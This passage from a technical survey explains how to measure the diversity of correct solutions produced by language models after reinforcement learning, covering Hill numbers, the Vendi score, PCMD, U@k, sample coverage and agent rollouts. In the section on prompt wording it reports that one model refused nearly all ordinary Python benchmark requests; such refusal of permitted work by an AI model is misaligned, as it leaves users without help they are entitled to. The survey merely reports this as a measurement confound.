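Low orders give rare modes more weight in the average, while at high orders the number depends almost entirely on the most common mode. If all modes are equally common, every order gives the same number. An effective number can't fall below 1, so when it fell from 3.77 to 1.23, the policy lost 92% of the diversity it could have lost.

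Which of two policies is more diverse can depend on q. A policy that splits its correct answers 80/5/5/5/5 has a diversity of 2.18 at order 1 and 1.54 at order 2. A policy that splits them 50/50 has a diversity of 2 at every order, so it is less diverse than the first at order 1 and more diverse at order 2. Leinster and Cobbold found such a reversal in survey data from a Caribbean coral reef. Between 1996 and 2005 the reef lost three species, but its diversity at order 1 and above rose by two to three effective species because the remaining coral was more evenly spread. They recommend plotting $D_q$ against q, which gives a curve called a diversity profile, and checking where the curves cross.

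The crossing matters in practice because which policy yields more modes depends on how many samples are drawn. Two correct samples from the 80/5/5/5/5 policy contain 1.35 distinct modes on average, compared with 1.5 from the 50/50 policy. With sixteen correct samples, the averages are 3.24 and 2.00. A long tail of rare modes therefore helps someone who draws many samples but adds little for someone who draws two.

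The order also determines how much a labelling error changes the diversity figure. If the judge wrongly puts one of the ninety leading rollouts in a mode of its own, richness rises by 20%, the order-1 number by 6% and the order-2 number by 2%. Jost favours order 1 because it weights each species exactly by its frequency. But order 2 is safer when the labels come from a fallible judge and there are a few dozen correct answers per prompt.

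### Ratios, averages and pooled runs

Researchers usually want to know what fraction of its diversity a policy kept, and a ratio of raw indices can give a badly wrong answer. Jost gives the example of two bird communities, in Costa Rica and Indonesia, that each have 50 equally common species and share none. Each community has half of the 100 species in total, but the Gini–Simpson index is 0.98 for each and 0.99 for the two combined, a ratio of 0.99. A policy that went from 100 equally common modes to 50 would have the same ratio, and a reader would conclude that training had removed only 1% of its diversity. This error matters for tasks with hundreds of valid answers, such as the Python problems in ModeBench.

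Hill numbers also handle an over-fine sorting rule better than the Gini–Simpson index does. If a rule splits every mode into two equal halves, for example by wording, every Hill number doubles, as Jost proves. In the running example, the order-2 number would fall from 7.55 to 2.46 instead of from 3.77 to 1.23, a loss of 67% either way. The Gini–Simpson index would fall from 0.87 to 0.59 instead of from 0.735 to 0.186, so the apparent loss would shrink from 75% to 32%. Real rules rarely split all modes equally or treat both policies alike, so this protection is only partial.

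To average diversity over prompts, one should average the index first and then convert the mean to an effective number of modes. If one prompt has a Gini–Simpson index of 0 and another has 0.9, the mean is 0.45, which converts to 1.82 effective modes. Converting first gives 1 and 10 effective modes, and the second prompt dominates their mean of 5.5. Jost recommends averaging first because the average of effective numbers can exceed the diversity of the pooled communities, whereas the average of the indices cannot. For the Gini–Simpson index, Jost recommends this order only when every community has equal weight, so each prompt should count equally however many correct answers it produced.

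Rollouts from different training runs should also stay separate, because each run can settle on a different mode. If five runs each use a single mode and no two agree, each run has an effective number of 1, while the pooled rollouts have an effective number of 5. The pooled figure would overstate the diversity of each collapsed policy, because the variety exists only between runs. d'Aliberti and colleagues observed a mild form of this effect when mixing the answers of two independent models covered more modes than either model alone. At order 1, pooled diversity exactly equals diversity within runs times diversity between runs.

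### Modes that resemble one another

Hill numbers treat any two modes as entirely different. A policy that divides its answers between two variants of one algebraic argument therefore scores 2, the same as a policy that divides them between algebra and geometry. Leinster and Cobbold remove this assumption with a table Z of similarities, in which $Z_{ij}$ runs from 0 for modes with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Their measure is

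$$D_q^Z=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad (Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j .$$

The quantity $(Zp)_i$, called the ordinariness of type i, is the average similarity between type i and a randomly drawn member of the community. It replaces the share $p_i$ in the Hill number, and equals $p_i$ when all different types have similarity 0. If two equally common modes have similarity 0.8, each has an ordinariness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the diversity is 1/0.9 = 1.11 at every order.

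A similarity-sensitive measure helps when the boundary between modes is disputed. Leinster and Cobbold take three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and suppose that a taxonomist splits the most common one into two equal halves. The Hill number of infinite order rises from 1.67 to 3.33. If the halves have a similarity of 0.9, the similarity-sensitive version rises only to 1.75. Similarly, a judge who can't decide whether two solutions use the same approach could give them a high similarity, and merging them or not would then hardly affect the result.

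The Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 is 1/(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's quadratic entropy, an older index that gives the expected dissimilarity between two random draws. Q reduces to the Gini–Simpson index when every pair of different species has dissimilarity 1 (Eguchi 2026, *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*).

The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, starts from individual samples and needs no modes. Take n rollouts and a similarity function, or kernel, under which every rollout has similarity 1 to itself. Put the pairwise similarities in an n × n matrix K and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of K/n. If the kernel is valid, these are non-negative and sum to 1, like a set of shares. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

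$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the definition to every order q by using the eigenvalues in Hill's formula in place of the shares. They also proved that if any two rollouts are either identical or completely dissimilar, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the modes, so the Vendi score equals the Hill number. For the labels in the running example, the Vendi scores would be 4.30 and 1.54.

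For two equally common modes with similarity 0.8, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the Vendi score is 1.38, compared with 1.11 for the Leinster–Cobbold measure. Geometry helps to explain the gap. If each solution is an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two solutions is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, then the eigenvalues are the shares of the total squared length that lie along perpendicular directions. In this example, 90% lies along the direction midway between the two arrows and 10% along the direction that separates them. The Vendi score is an effective number of these directions, whereas the Leinster–Cobbold measure depends only on how closely a solution resembles a randomly drawn one.

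At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold value is the reciprocal of the average similarity between two random rollouts, and the Vendi value is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity. Squaring turns 0.8 into 0.64, so the average falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and the diversity rises from 1.11 to 1.22. Lower orders give the small second eigenvalue more weight, which accounts for the remaining increase to 1.38.

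Friedman and Dieng also emphasise that their Vendi score, unlike the Leinster–Cobbold value, responds to correlations between features. Suppose a solution can use algebra or geometry and can argue directly or by contradiction, and that the similarity of two solutions is the fraction of these two choices they share. One policy uses all four combinations equally. Another uses only direct algebraic arguments and geometric arguments by contradiction, each half the time. Under both policies, every solution has an average similarity of 0.5 to one drawn at random from the same policy, so the Leinster–Cobbold value is 2. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first policy and 2 for the second. If combining the choices freely counts as diversity, the Vendi score is the better measure here.

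The eigenvalue-based score, though, requires that no eigenvalue of the similarity matrix be negative, and similarities that a language-model judge assigns pair by pair can break this condition. For example, if solution B matches both A and C but A and C differ completely, one eigenvalue is negative and the score is undefined. The Leinster–Cobbold formula still works on the same similarities and gives 1.29 at order 2. Computing time seldom matters for either measure at the scale of one prompt. Finding the eigenvalues for n rollouts takes time proportional to n³, which is negligible when n is a hundred.

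### How the kernel can decide the result

Leinster and Cobbold compared six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. The canopy was more diverse when they treated all species as wholly different. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for orders above about 1. At order 2, their counts give 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey without similarity, and 2.43 and 2.84 with it. The canopy's figure fell more because most of its butterflies belonged to a single genus. A comparison of two policies could likewise depend on whether two algebraic methods count as similar.

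With an embedding kernel, the scaffolding that correct solutions share can make different approaches look alike. Suppose the kernel gives 1 to solutions in the same mode and 0.9 to solutions in different modes. The Leinster–Cobbold measure of order 2 then falls from 1.08 to 1.02 in the running example, instead of from 3.77 to 1.23. It still shows the collapse, but the drop is almost too small to notice.

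Variation in wording has the opposite effect and raises the Vendi score. Suppose a policy uses one mode but words every solution differently, so that each pair among 100 rollouts has similarity 0.8. One eigenvalue is 0.802 and the other 99 are 0.002 each. Together, the small eigenvalues bring the Vendi score to 4.09, close to the 4.30 of the five-mode policy before training. With 1,000 rollouts from the same policy, the score would be 6.55. The Leinster–Cobbold value is 1.25 in both cases. Pasarkar and Dieng's tests on simple shapes agree with this arithmetic: variation within a class tends to raise Vendi scores of low order but has less effect on the score of infinite order. A Vendi score computed from text embeddings therefore needs the paraphrase test as much as any sorting rule does, and a higher order makes it less sensitive to wording.

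*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices matter in real data, using coronavirus genomes from the United Kingdom. Two established systems for classifying variants, one finer than the other, gave Hill numbers that differed in both level and trend over time. The Vendi score avoids classification but depends on q. When a new variant took over, measured diversity dropped at low q, because the new variant had little internal variety, but spiked at high q, because two distinct variants were circulating together.

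Leinster and Cobbold accept that measuring diversity this way is subjective, since it depends on which characteristics matter. They argue that ignoring similarity is also a choice, because it sets every similarity between different species to 0. This is a fair defence of similarity-sensitive measures, but it means that researchers must fix the kernel before training, like the sorting rule. For accepted rollouts that already have reliable labels, the ordinary Hill number is easier to check. A similarity-sensitive figure is most useful as a second calculation.

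### Measures made for language models

Many rollouts are wrong, which the ecological indices do not take into account. Measures designed for language models differ mainly in how they treat these failures.

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), from d'Aliberti and colleagues, sets them aside. It is the Gini–Simpson index of the accepted rollouts, that is, the chance that two accepted rollouts for one prompt belong to different modes. If $n_m$ of the $n_+$ accepted rollouts are in mode m, the estimate is

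$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}}=1-\frac{\sum_m n_m(n_m-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)} .$$

For the counts in the example, this gives 0.742 and 0.188. Inserting the observed shares in the index gives slightly lower values, 0.735 and 0.186, because it in effect lets a rollout pair with itself, which overstates agreement. The estimate needs at least two accepted rollouts, and PCMD is undefined rather than zero for a prompt that the policy never solves. The corresponding effective number of modes is 1/(1 − PCMD), the Hill number of order 2.

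PCMD is calculated only from accepted rollouts, so it can be low for a strong model and high for a weak one. On the first three levels of ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that commercial frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly with a mean PCMD of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 and answered 27.3% correctly.

The number of unique correct strategies among k samples, U@k, lets failures count against the policy. "Strategy" is the word that Moussa and colleagues use for a mode. If $c_s$ of n rollouts are correct and belong to mode s, then

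$$\text{U@}k=\sum_s\left[1-\binom{n-c_s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that a random subset of k rollouts contains none from mode s, so the sum is the expected number of modes in the subset. D'Aliberti and colleagues call this quantity distinct@K. When k equals n, as in the U@128 that Moussa and colleagues compute from 128 rollouts, it is the number of correct modes observed. This measure shows differences that pass@k misses. On one SQL benchmark, two training methods solved 73.7% and 74.8% of questions within 128 samples but produced 6.2 and 9.1 distinct modes per question.

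U@k rises with accuracy, which can hide a collapse in diversity. Suppose the shares in the running example come from a hard prompt on which the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 90%. U@8 then rises from 0.73 to 1.63, because the starting policy often produced no correct answer in eight attempts. U@128 barely changes, from 4.26 to 4.27, because with 128 samples both policies produce most of their modes, and the measure behaves like richness. D'Aliberti and colleagues also report distinct@K minus pass@K, the expected number of modes beyond the first. That difference still rises from 0.16 to 0.63 at K = 8, so subtracting pass@K doesn't remove the influence of accuracy, as they acknowledge.

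Effective diversity, which Shypula and colleagues devised to measure quality and diversity jointly, is the chance that two random samples are both correct and different. Moussa and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{ED}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j\,\big(1-\text{sim}(y_i,y_j)\big),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if rollout $y_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. They use a graded similarity between syntax trees, so their figure is an expected dissimilarity and not strictly a probability. If similarity is simply 1 within a mode and 0 between modes, the expected value for a prompt with acceptance rate P is P² × PCMD. A policy that doubles its accuracy can therefore lose three quarters of its PCMD with no change in effective diversity. In the example, where accuracy rises ninefold, effective diversity rises from 0.007 to 0.150 while the policy puts 90% of its correct answers into one mode.

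None of these figures depends on which modes survive. A policy that replaced all five of its modes with five new ones in the same proportions would keep the same PCMD, U@k and Hill numbers. Strategy retention, also from Moussa and colleagues, fills this gap. Let $S_0(x)$ be the modes that the starting model produces for question x, $S_m(x)$ those that the trained model produces, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the questions on which the starting model produces at least two. Retention is

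$$\text{Ret}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{Q}}\frac{|S_m(x)\cap S_0(x)|}{|S_0(x)|} .$$

Retention counts each mode once, whatever its frequency, so it is 100% in the running example. New modes don't raise it. Retention can also fall below 100% for a model that hasn't changed, because a mode with a 1% chance per rollout will be missing from a new set of 128 rollouts about 28% of the time. Computing retention between two sets of samples from the starting model gives the ceiling for comparison.

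### Which figures to report together

The table applies each measure to the running example, with acceptance rising from 10% to 90%.

| Measure | Question it answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | How often is a rollout accepted? | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| PCMD | How often do two accepted rollouts use different modes? | 0.735 | 0.186 |
| Hill number of order 2 | How many equally common modes would give that PCMD? | 3.77 | 1.23 |
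| U@8 | How many correct modes will a user find in eight samples? | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| U@128 | How many will a user find in 128 samples? | 4.26 | 4.27 |
| Effective diversity | How often are two samples both correct and different? | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Retention | What share of the starting model's modes still appear? | – | 100% |

Someone could cite any of the last four rows to show that training had preserved diversity, or cite PCMD to show that diversity had collapsed. All the figures are correct. They describe a policy that has become far more reliable and can still use five methods, but almost always uses one.

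A study of diversity loss should lead with PCMD and its effective number, because these are the figures in the table that higher accuracy alone can't raise on a given prompt. It should also report pass@1, since a loss of variety means something different when accuracy has doubled than when it hasn't changed. U@k reflects the variety users will see if k is the number of samples they actually draw, and it should appear with pass@k at the same k. Retention, with the starting model's own figure as a ceiling, shows whether the loss of probability eliminated whole modes. The study can leave out effective diversity, because it combines two quantities that the other figures measure separately.

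These figures still need correcting for differences in sample size and in the prompts that each policy solves. If a paper publishes the number of rollouts and the count in each mode for every prompt, other researchers can make those corrections and compute any measure in the table, or a Hill number of any other order, without running the model again.

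## Drawing enough samples and comparing models fairly

Suppose a starting model solves a prompt 25% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four modes. After training, it solves the prompt 90% of the time, with 85% of its correct answers in one mode and 5% in each of the other three. Eight rollouts contain an average of 1.61 distinct correct modes before training and 1.92 after, which looks like a gain in diversity even though PCMD falls from 0.75 to 0.27. The count rises because eight rollouts contain two correct answers on average before training and 7.2 after, so the trained model has more chances to produce a second mode.

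### Holding the number of correct answers fixed

Counting modes among a fixed number of correct answers removes this effect. Eight correct answers contain 3.60 modes on average before training and 2.01 after. Lee and colleagues measure approach coverage, cov@N, this way, with N set to 16. They estimate cov@16 from up to 64 correct solutions per problem, using the formula for U@k with the wrong answers left out. For N = 2, cov@N equals 1 + PCMD.

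A weaker model needs more rollouts to produce the same number of correct answers. Getting 16 correct answers takes 64 rollouts on average at 25% accuracy and 800 at 2%. Drawing more rollouts from the weaker model is fair because the number of failures doesn't change how its correct rollouts are distributed over modes.

In the programming experiment by Shypula and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning produced more distinct valid programs among 32 samples than models with only supervised fine-tuning, with an effect size of +2.49, or about two and a half standard deviations. The result reversed when the comparison included only valid programs, because two valid programs from the models trained by reinforcement learning behaved differently less often, with an effect size of −3.12.

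The second test compared pairs because dividing the number of distinct programs by the number of valid ones causes the opposite error. That share falls as more valid programs are drawn, since new ones increasingly repeat earlier ones. If a model produces four distinct programs equally often, the share is on average 0.45 for eight valid programs and 0.25 for sixteen. A model that became twice as accurate, with no other change, would therefore seem to have lost almost half its diversity.

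### Prompts that only one model solves

Measuring only correct answers creates a selection problem, because PCMD needs at least two accepted rollouts per prompt. With eight rollouts, a model with 25% accuracy on a prompt meets this requirement 63% of the time, while a model with 5% accuracy meets it only 6% of the time. Hard prompts are therefore left out of the weaker model's average more often than the stronger model's.

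Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a PCMD of 0.6, and half are hard, with a PCMD of 0.2, and training changes neither value. If the starting model solves only the easy prompts and the trained model solves every prompt, mean PCMD over solved prompts falls from 0.6 to 0.4 although no prompt has lost any diversity. If the hard prompts were the more varied ones, adding them to the average would hide a real loss. This is plausible in mathematics, where harder benchmarks have more problems with several workable approaches.

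The usual solution is to average both models over only the prompts on which both have enough correct answers. In their main comparisons, d'Aliberti and colleagues instead averaged each policy over its own eligible prompts, requiring at least 20 for each policy. They acknowledged that a difference between policies can partly reflect which prompts qualify. As a check, they drew 64 new responses per prompt on the graph-colouring and planning tasks and kept only prompts that both policies had solved at least twice. PCMD was still lower after training with Dr. GRPO in all 30 runs.

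The drawback of using shared prompts is that they exclude problems the starting model couldn't solve. Lee and colleagues kept only problems that every version of their three-billion-parameter model, including the starting model, had solved at least 16 times. Their comparison is sound for those problems, but it doesn't cover harder ones, where training may have changed the model most. Measuring diversity separately on prompts that only the trained model solves would at least show whether it solves them in one way or several.

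### Modes too rare to appear

A mode with a probability of 1% per rollout has an 8% chance of appearing in a sample of 8 rollouts and a 72% chance of appearing in a sample of 128. It takes 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the mode's probability. Two samples of different sizes can therefore differ in richness even if they come from the same policy.

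*Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* describes richness as highly dependent on sample size, Shannon diversity as moderately dependent and Simpson diversity as weakly dependent. The PCMD estimate is right on average for two or more accepted rollouts, but converting it into an effective number of modes introduces bias. If a prompt has only two accepted rollouts and they belong to different modes, the estimated PCMD is 1 and the effective number is infinite. This is another reason to average PCMD over prompts before converting it.

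For the indices that do depend on sample size, one needs to know how complete a sample is. Sample coverage is the share of the policy's probability that lies on modes already seen, here counting only correct answers. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where n is the number of accepted rollouts and $f_1$ is the number of singletons, modes that occur exactly once. To see why it works, set aside each rollout in turn and ask whether its mode occurs among the others. It doesn't if the rollout is a singleton, so $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the next rollout would show something new. Suppose 40 accepted rollouts fall into nine modes with counts of 20, 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Estimated coverage is 1 − 4/40 = 90%.

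A sample can have high coverage and still miss most of the modes. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* gives the example of a community with three dominant species, which make up 50%, 30% and 15% of all individuals, and 100 others with 0.05% each. Three observations, one of each dominant species, cover 95% of the community but only 3% of its species. Coverage can be estimated accurately from the sample because, unlike the number of species, it depends little on how the remaining 5% is divided up.

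The estimate can mislead when a policy has collapsed. If all eight accepted rollouts belong to one mode, there are no singletons, so estimated coverage is 100%. But a policy that used other modes for 31% of its correct answers would still produce eight rollouts in its leading mode about one time in twenty. Coverage estimated from a handful of rollouts is too imprecise to show that a policy has lost its other modes.

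The Chao1 estimator goes further and estimates how many modes exist in total. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012), which applies species statistics to lists compiled by online workers, gives it as

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of modes observed and $f_2$ the number that occur exactly twice. In the example above, this gives 9 + 16/4 = 13 modes. The result is best read as a lower bound. If all modes were equally common, the formula would be about right on average in a large sample, but if the unseen modes are rarer than the seen ones, there are more of them than it suggests.

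Chao1 is fragile because it estimates the number of missing modes from only the rarest observations. If a judge wrongly gives one of the 20 rollouts in the leading mode a label of its own, the estimate rises from 13 to 16.25. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out that Chao1 also needs modes that occur exactly twice. In the community with 100 very rare species, about nine in ten samples of size 100 would contain no species that occurs exactly twice. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species of program behaviour, cites evidence that the accuracy of such estimators depends strongly on how even the distribution is and how complete the sample is. Reinforcement learning makes the distribution over modes less even, so the estimator's error can differ between the two models being compared. Chao1 is useful for warning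 that modes are missing, but it is a poor basis for ranking policies.

### Comparing at equal coverage

Rarefaction makes two samples comparable by reducing the larger one. The simplest version reduces both to the same number of accepted rollouts. Estimating diversity at a smaller sample size in this way introduces no bias, but according to *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, no unbiased estimator exists for samples larger than the one collected. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) reports that the standard Good–Toulmin method of extrapolation performs well up to double the collected sample size but can become unstable beyond that.

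Equal sample sizes still understate differences in richness. Suppose policy A has 10 equally common modes and policy B has 20. A sample of 20 correct answers contains an average of 8.8 modes for A and 12.8 for B, a ratio of 1.46 instead of 2. Coverage is 88% for A but only 64% for B. Policy A needs only about 10 answers to reach roughly 64% coverage, and these contain 6.5 modes on average, so the ratio becomes 1.97. *On species richness and rarefaction* credits Chao and Jost with showing that comparing richness at equal coverage preserves such ratios.

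Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this method to the factual claims that language models make. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 prompt templates for each topic, and split the responses into about 70 million claims. Claims that implied each other counted as the same type. They then computed Hill–Shannon diversity, the Hill number of order 1. Their coverage formula refines Good–Turing by also using $f_2$:

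$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}.$$

For the 40 rollouts above, it gives 90.25%, which is close to 90%. For each topic, they found the model with the lowest coverage and reduced the other models' samples to match that coverage.

They also included a baseline of up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search. Its coverage was much lower than the models', and reducing every model's sample to match would have discarded most of the data, so they reduced the search sample only where its coverage was above the minimum. Search had an average diversity of 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The gap at equal coverage should be larger, because the search sample was less complete.

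Clustering errors affect these numbers. An automated check judged that about 14% of the unclustered claims it examined belonged in an existing cluster. Each of these claims is wrongly counted as a singleton, which lowers estimated coverage and tends to raise measured diversity. If the error affects all models equally, their ranking stays the same, but the absolute diversity figures are probably too high. The results also depend on which models are included, since adding one poorly sampled model lowers the coverage at which all the others are compared.

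### Correcting a sample that is too small

When researchers can't draw more samples, they can correct the index instead. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for semantic entropy, the Shannon entropy of the different meanings among a model's answers to a question. Researchers commonly compute it from ten answers, but putting the observed share of each meaning into the entropy formula underestimates it on average, because meanings that didn't appear contribute nothing.

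Suppose ten answers fall into four meanings with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Good–Turing coverage is 80%. Treating coverage as the fraction of meanings seen gives an estimated "alphabet" of 4/0.8 = 5 meanings. This is rough because coverage is a share of probability, not of meanings. The Chao–Shen estimator of entropy uses the same information more carefully. It multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear in the sample. Here it raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45, or from 3.2 effective meanings to 4.3.

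Chao–Shen fails when every answer appears only once, and it leaves the observed shares unadjusted when no answer appears only once. McCabe and colleagues therefore used the larger of two estimates of alphabet size, the Good–Turing estimate and one based on how strongly the answers imply one another. They tested this hybrid on five models and four sets of questions, treating an entropy computed from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities as the true value. The hybrid had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations. For Gemma-3 on biomedical questions, the error was 1.79 without correction, 1.10 with Chao–Shen and 0.69 with the hybrid.

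No correction is best for every purpose. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions and found that the estimators with the least bias tended to have the most variance when there were more types than samples. Both matter in a study of one prompt, but bias matters more in a study that averages over hundreds of prompts, because averaging reduces random error but not shared bias. PCMD, which needs no correction, is then the safer choice unless the study focuses on rare modes.

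### Temperature and prompt wording

Evaluators also choose the sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-5.6 Sol, with explicit reasoning switched off, on 480 prompts with eight responses each. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the number of distinct correct modes per prompt from 0.67 to 1.15 and reduced single-response accuracy from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21% and the number of modes from 1.93 to 0.98, largely because most responses reached the length limit.

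Sampling at temperature 1, with no restriction on which tokens the model may choose, draws from the policy itself. D'Aliberti and colleagues use this setting in both training and evaluation. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and can remove rare modes. If the model will run with other settings, the study should measure it under those settings too. Testing several temperatures also shows whether a user could recover the lost variety without retraining. For the small models that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, PCMD never rose above 0.021 at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 on the four tasks where they could measure it.

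Prompt wording can reverse a comparison between models. On the second level of the Python task, Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 requests in the benchmark's standard wording, so it produced only 0.02 distinct correct modes per prompt, compared with 1.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a more direct request and no system message, Claude Opus 5 answered every prompt correctly and produced 1.38 modes, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped to 0.45, partly because it used a format that the verifier rejected. Neither wording gives a fair ranking of the two models' diversity, because the counts mostly reflect how often the verifier accepted an answer.

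A prompt's wording can affect diversity even when accuracy is controlled for. On the algebra task, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of operations and compared equal numbers of correct answers. Eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more modes without the hint than with it, while the small trained models they tested still used a single mode. A loss of diversity that persists under several wordings is better evidence of a change in the policy than one that appears under a single wording.

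Rollouts from different prompt wordings should stay separate for the same reason as rollouts from different training runs. Pooling works for Wright and colleagues, who wanted to know what a population of users with different questions would see, but not for a study of how many solutions one user can get by sampling again.

### Prompts, runs and intervals

For a given budget, many prompts with a few correct answers each are usually better than a few prompts with many. With the 85/5/5/5 split, the standard deviation of estimated PCMD is 0.20 with eight correct answers and 0.05 with 128. If 1,024 correct answers are used in total, the average has a sampling error of 0.018 whether they come from 128 prompts with eight each or eight prompts with 128 each. But eight prompts represent a whole benchmark poorly. Large samples per prompt are worthwhile for finding rare modes or measuring retention.

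Pooling pairs of correct answers across prompts would give easy prompts more weight. If one prompt has 32 correct answers and another has four, they supply 496 and 6 pairs. If their PCMDs are 0.1 and 0.6, weighting the prompts equally gives a mean of 0.35, but pooling the pairs gives 0.11, close to the first prompt's value. The pooled average would also shift towards newly solved prompts as training progressed.

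A bootstrap over prompts gives a confidence interval for the mean. It resamples the prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the mean, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Wright and colleagues resample topics in this way. Resampling individual rollouts as if they were independent would usually make the interval too narrow, because rollouts for one prompt share the same set of possible solutions. When comparing two models on the same prompts, one should compute the difference for each prompt and bootstrap those differences. Lee and colleagues test paired differences in one experiment, and note that this is not the same as checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

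This interval treats the trained model as fixed, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' settings on the Python task, two runs that differed only in random seed ended with pass@8 of 0.17 and 1.00, so their average of 0.59 is far from both results.

Repeating the training can also change which method looks best. In Lee and colleagues' first runs, a method that rewards differences between embeddings had a cov@16 of 1.85, compared with 1.79 for plain GRPO. Averaged over three seeds, the figures were 1.69 and 1.71. The starting model scored 2.30, so the loss from training was much larger than the variation between runs. Even with only three seeds, the standard 95% interval for GRPO, about 1.48 to 1.93, is entirely below the starting model's score. The data therefore support the claim that training reduced the number of approaches, but they don't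 show which method is better.

### What to report

A reader can check a claimed loss of diversity if the study gives:

- the number of prompts, and the number of rollouts and accepted rollouts per prompt for each model;
- the temperature, any restriction on token choice, the length limit and the full wording of the prompt, with the share of responses that were refusals or hit the limit;
- accuracy beside every diversity figure, and at least one figure computed from a fixed number of correct answers;
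- the rule for excluding prompts, how many each model lost under it, and the result on the prompts that both models solved;
- estimated sample coverage for each model, and values at equal coverage for richness or a Hill number of order 1;
- the result of every training run, and not only their mean;
- a 95% interval for the paired difference, with a statement of whether it reflects variation between prompts, between runs or both;
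- the same comparison at a second temperature and with a second wording.

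## Measuring agents that act over many turns

The measures so far treat a rollout as one answer to one prompt. In an agent's rollout, the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, reads the observation that comes back, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of turns. Two rollouts can therefore differ at several levels. For example, a search agent that looks up twice when a bridge opened might reason in different words and send different queries, yet read the same page and report the same year. The two rollouts differ in their text and actions but not in the states they visit or their result, so researchers have to state the level at which they count modes.

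### Chance events and early choices

Some of the variety in an agent's rollouts comes from the environment. Let $h_t$ be the context at turn t, $a_t$ what the model writes and $o_t$ the observation it receives. The entropy of whole rollouts splits into

$$H(\text{rollout})=\sum_t H(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t H(o_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

and only the first sum belongs to the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained agents on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen grid without falling into a hole, in which 2% of intended moves go wrong. Over ten moves, 18% of rollouts contain at least one slip. About a third of all pairs of rollouts would therefore differ even if the policy always made the same choice in the same position, and a PCMD computed from sequences of positions would be about 0.33 for a policy with no variety at all. Fixing the environment's random seed removes this part.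 Where that is impossible, as with live web search, one can save a context and sample several next actions from it.

Early choices also restrict later ones. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a limit of 75 rounds of tool calls. They argue that an early decision can settle which person or place the agent investigates and which sources it trusts, so a small loss of entropy per action can remove most of the possible search paths. They don't count paths, but simple arithmetic supports their argument. If a rollout contains ten independent two-way choices and training moves each from 80/20 to 95/5, the effective number of options per choice (the Hill number of order 2) falls from 1.47 to 1.10, while the effective number of complete paths falls from 47 to 2.7.

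Average policy entropy can miss such a loss. If an agent's first query selects one of four equally likely lines of inquiry, that choice carries 1.39 nats of entropy. If training makes the agent always choose the same line, the average over a 10,000-token rollout falls by only 0.00014 nats per token. Treating every distinct sequence of actions as a separate mode overstates diversity, because nearly every pair of long rollouts differs somewhere. With the 80/20 choices above, 98% of pairs differ. It is more useful to compare rollouts on a few consequential features, such as the first query, the set of tools used or the set of pages opened.

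### Reasoning that no longer depends on the task

Every measure that compares rollouts within a prompt has a blind spot. An agent can vary its reasoning each time it attempts a task and still draw on the same stock of phrases for all tasks. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. Let X be the context just before the model reasons, including earlier observations, actions and reasoning, and let Z be the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits exactly into two parts:

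$$H(Z)=H(Z\mid X)+I(X;Z).$$

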